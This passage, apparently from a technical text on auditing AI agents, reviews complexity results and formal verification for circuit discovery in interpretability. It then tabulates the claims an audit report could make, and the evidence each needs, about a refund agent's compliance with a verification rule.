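An auditor can look for the part of the network that produces an agent's behaviour instead of summarising the behaviour. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that reproduces some behaviour when the rest is switched off or held at fixed values. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding a circuit of limited size is NP-complete if the circuit only has to match the network on one given input. If it has to match on every input, the problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, so it probably can't be translated directly into a problem for a SAT solver. The difficulty remains even for shallow networks, and no efficient method can guarantee a nearly smallest circuit under any of the five kinds of approximation they studied.

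A quasi-minimal circuit is a weaker goal that is easy to reach. It matches the network on the given input and contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks the match. To find one, we order the neurons and switch them off from one end. The full network matches and the empty one doesn't, so at some point switching off one more neuron breaks the match. A binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons. But the circuit may contain many neurons it doesn't need, and it may fail on other inputs.

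Adolfi and colleagues think popular methods, which remove one component at a time, succeed mainly at this easier task. That would explain why circuits often look faithful in tests and then fail elsewhere. Adolfi and colleagues acknowledge that trained networks could have a structure that makes better circuits easy to find, but say the evidence so far is against it.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) obtain stronger guarantees for small image classifiers. They give the circuit and the full network the same input and use a verifier to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input within a small distance of the chosen examples. A circuit is robust if it stays faithful throughout this neighbourhood. The table compares this method with a standard one that tests only sampled inputs.

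| Dataset | Components, sampling | Robust circuits, sampling | Components, proof | Robust circuits, proof | Time per circuit, proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST (digits) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

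The sampling method takes less than a second, but most of its circuits fail on inputs very close to the ones it tested. The proven circuits are only slightly larger, but their guarantee covers only inputs near the chosen examples. Current verifiers also can't handle the largest models.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish several meanings of "minimal". In one of their examples, removing any single component from a three-component circuit breaks it, but removing a particular pair leaves a working circuit, so a search that removes one component at a time would stop too early. They prove that this can't happen if the circuit must also stay faithful when the switched-off components take any values from a sufficiently wide range. Under that requirement, adding components never breaks a faithful circuit.

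A circuit locates a computation in the network, while a finite-state summary describes how earlier messages affect later actions. The refund rule covers a whole session, so a circuit that explains one refund can't show whether the agent follows the rule. However, a circuit might show where a recurrent network stores the fact that a customer is verified, which would help the developer define the regions for U and V.

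### Claims an audit report might make

The table lists possible claims, roughly from weakest to strongest. The entries for the refund agent assume a deterministic language model that reads the whole conversation, unless they mention the one-bit design. They also assume that the auditor fixed the two-state summary before testing it on 3,000 new, independent sessions.

| Claim | Evidence required | Refund agent |
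|---|---|---|
| These runs fit this machine. | The logs, the labelling rules and a replay of every run | Every logged session fits the two-state table. A machine that permits everything would fit too. |
| The labels are right for at least a stated share of messages. | A random sample labelled by hand | With no errors in 300 messages from different sessions, at least 99% are right, with 95% confidence. |
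| Any faithful summary needs at least $k$ states. | $k$ histories, with a continuation that separates each pair | A request gets *ask* at the start and *refund* after a verification, so $k = 2$. |
| The machine keeps the rule. | A model checker's result, or a supplied proof that the auditor has checked | The table allows no refund without a verification since the last one. |
| The agent rarely departs from the machine. | New, independent sessions from a stated population | With no disagreement in 3,000 sessions, the rate is at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, for similar customers. |
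| The agent rarely breaks the rule. | The evidence for the two previous claims, or a direct check of the same sessions | At most 0.1% of sessions, with the same confidence and for the same customers, if the labels are right. |
| The system around the agent never lets a violation through. | A proof or inspection of the software that blocks forbidden actions | The payment tool refuses any refund without an unused verification, whatever the agent requests. |
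| The agent matches the machine on every history. | An exact comparison, or exhaustive tests with a proven limit on the agent's memory | Six queries prove it for the one-bit design. It remains unproven for the agent that reads whole conversations. |
| The agent never breaks the rule. | A match on all possible histories, a proof for the machine, reliable labels, and a complete environment model if the proof uses one | True of the one-bit design if the labels are right. For the agent that reads whole conversations, the report can claim only the 0.1% bound. |
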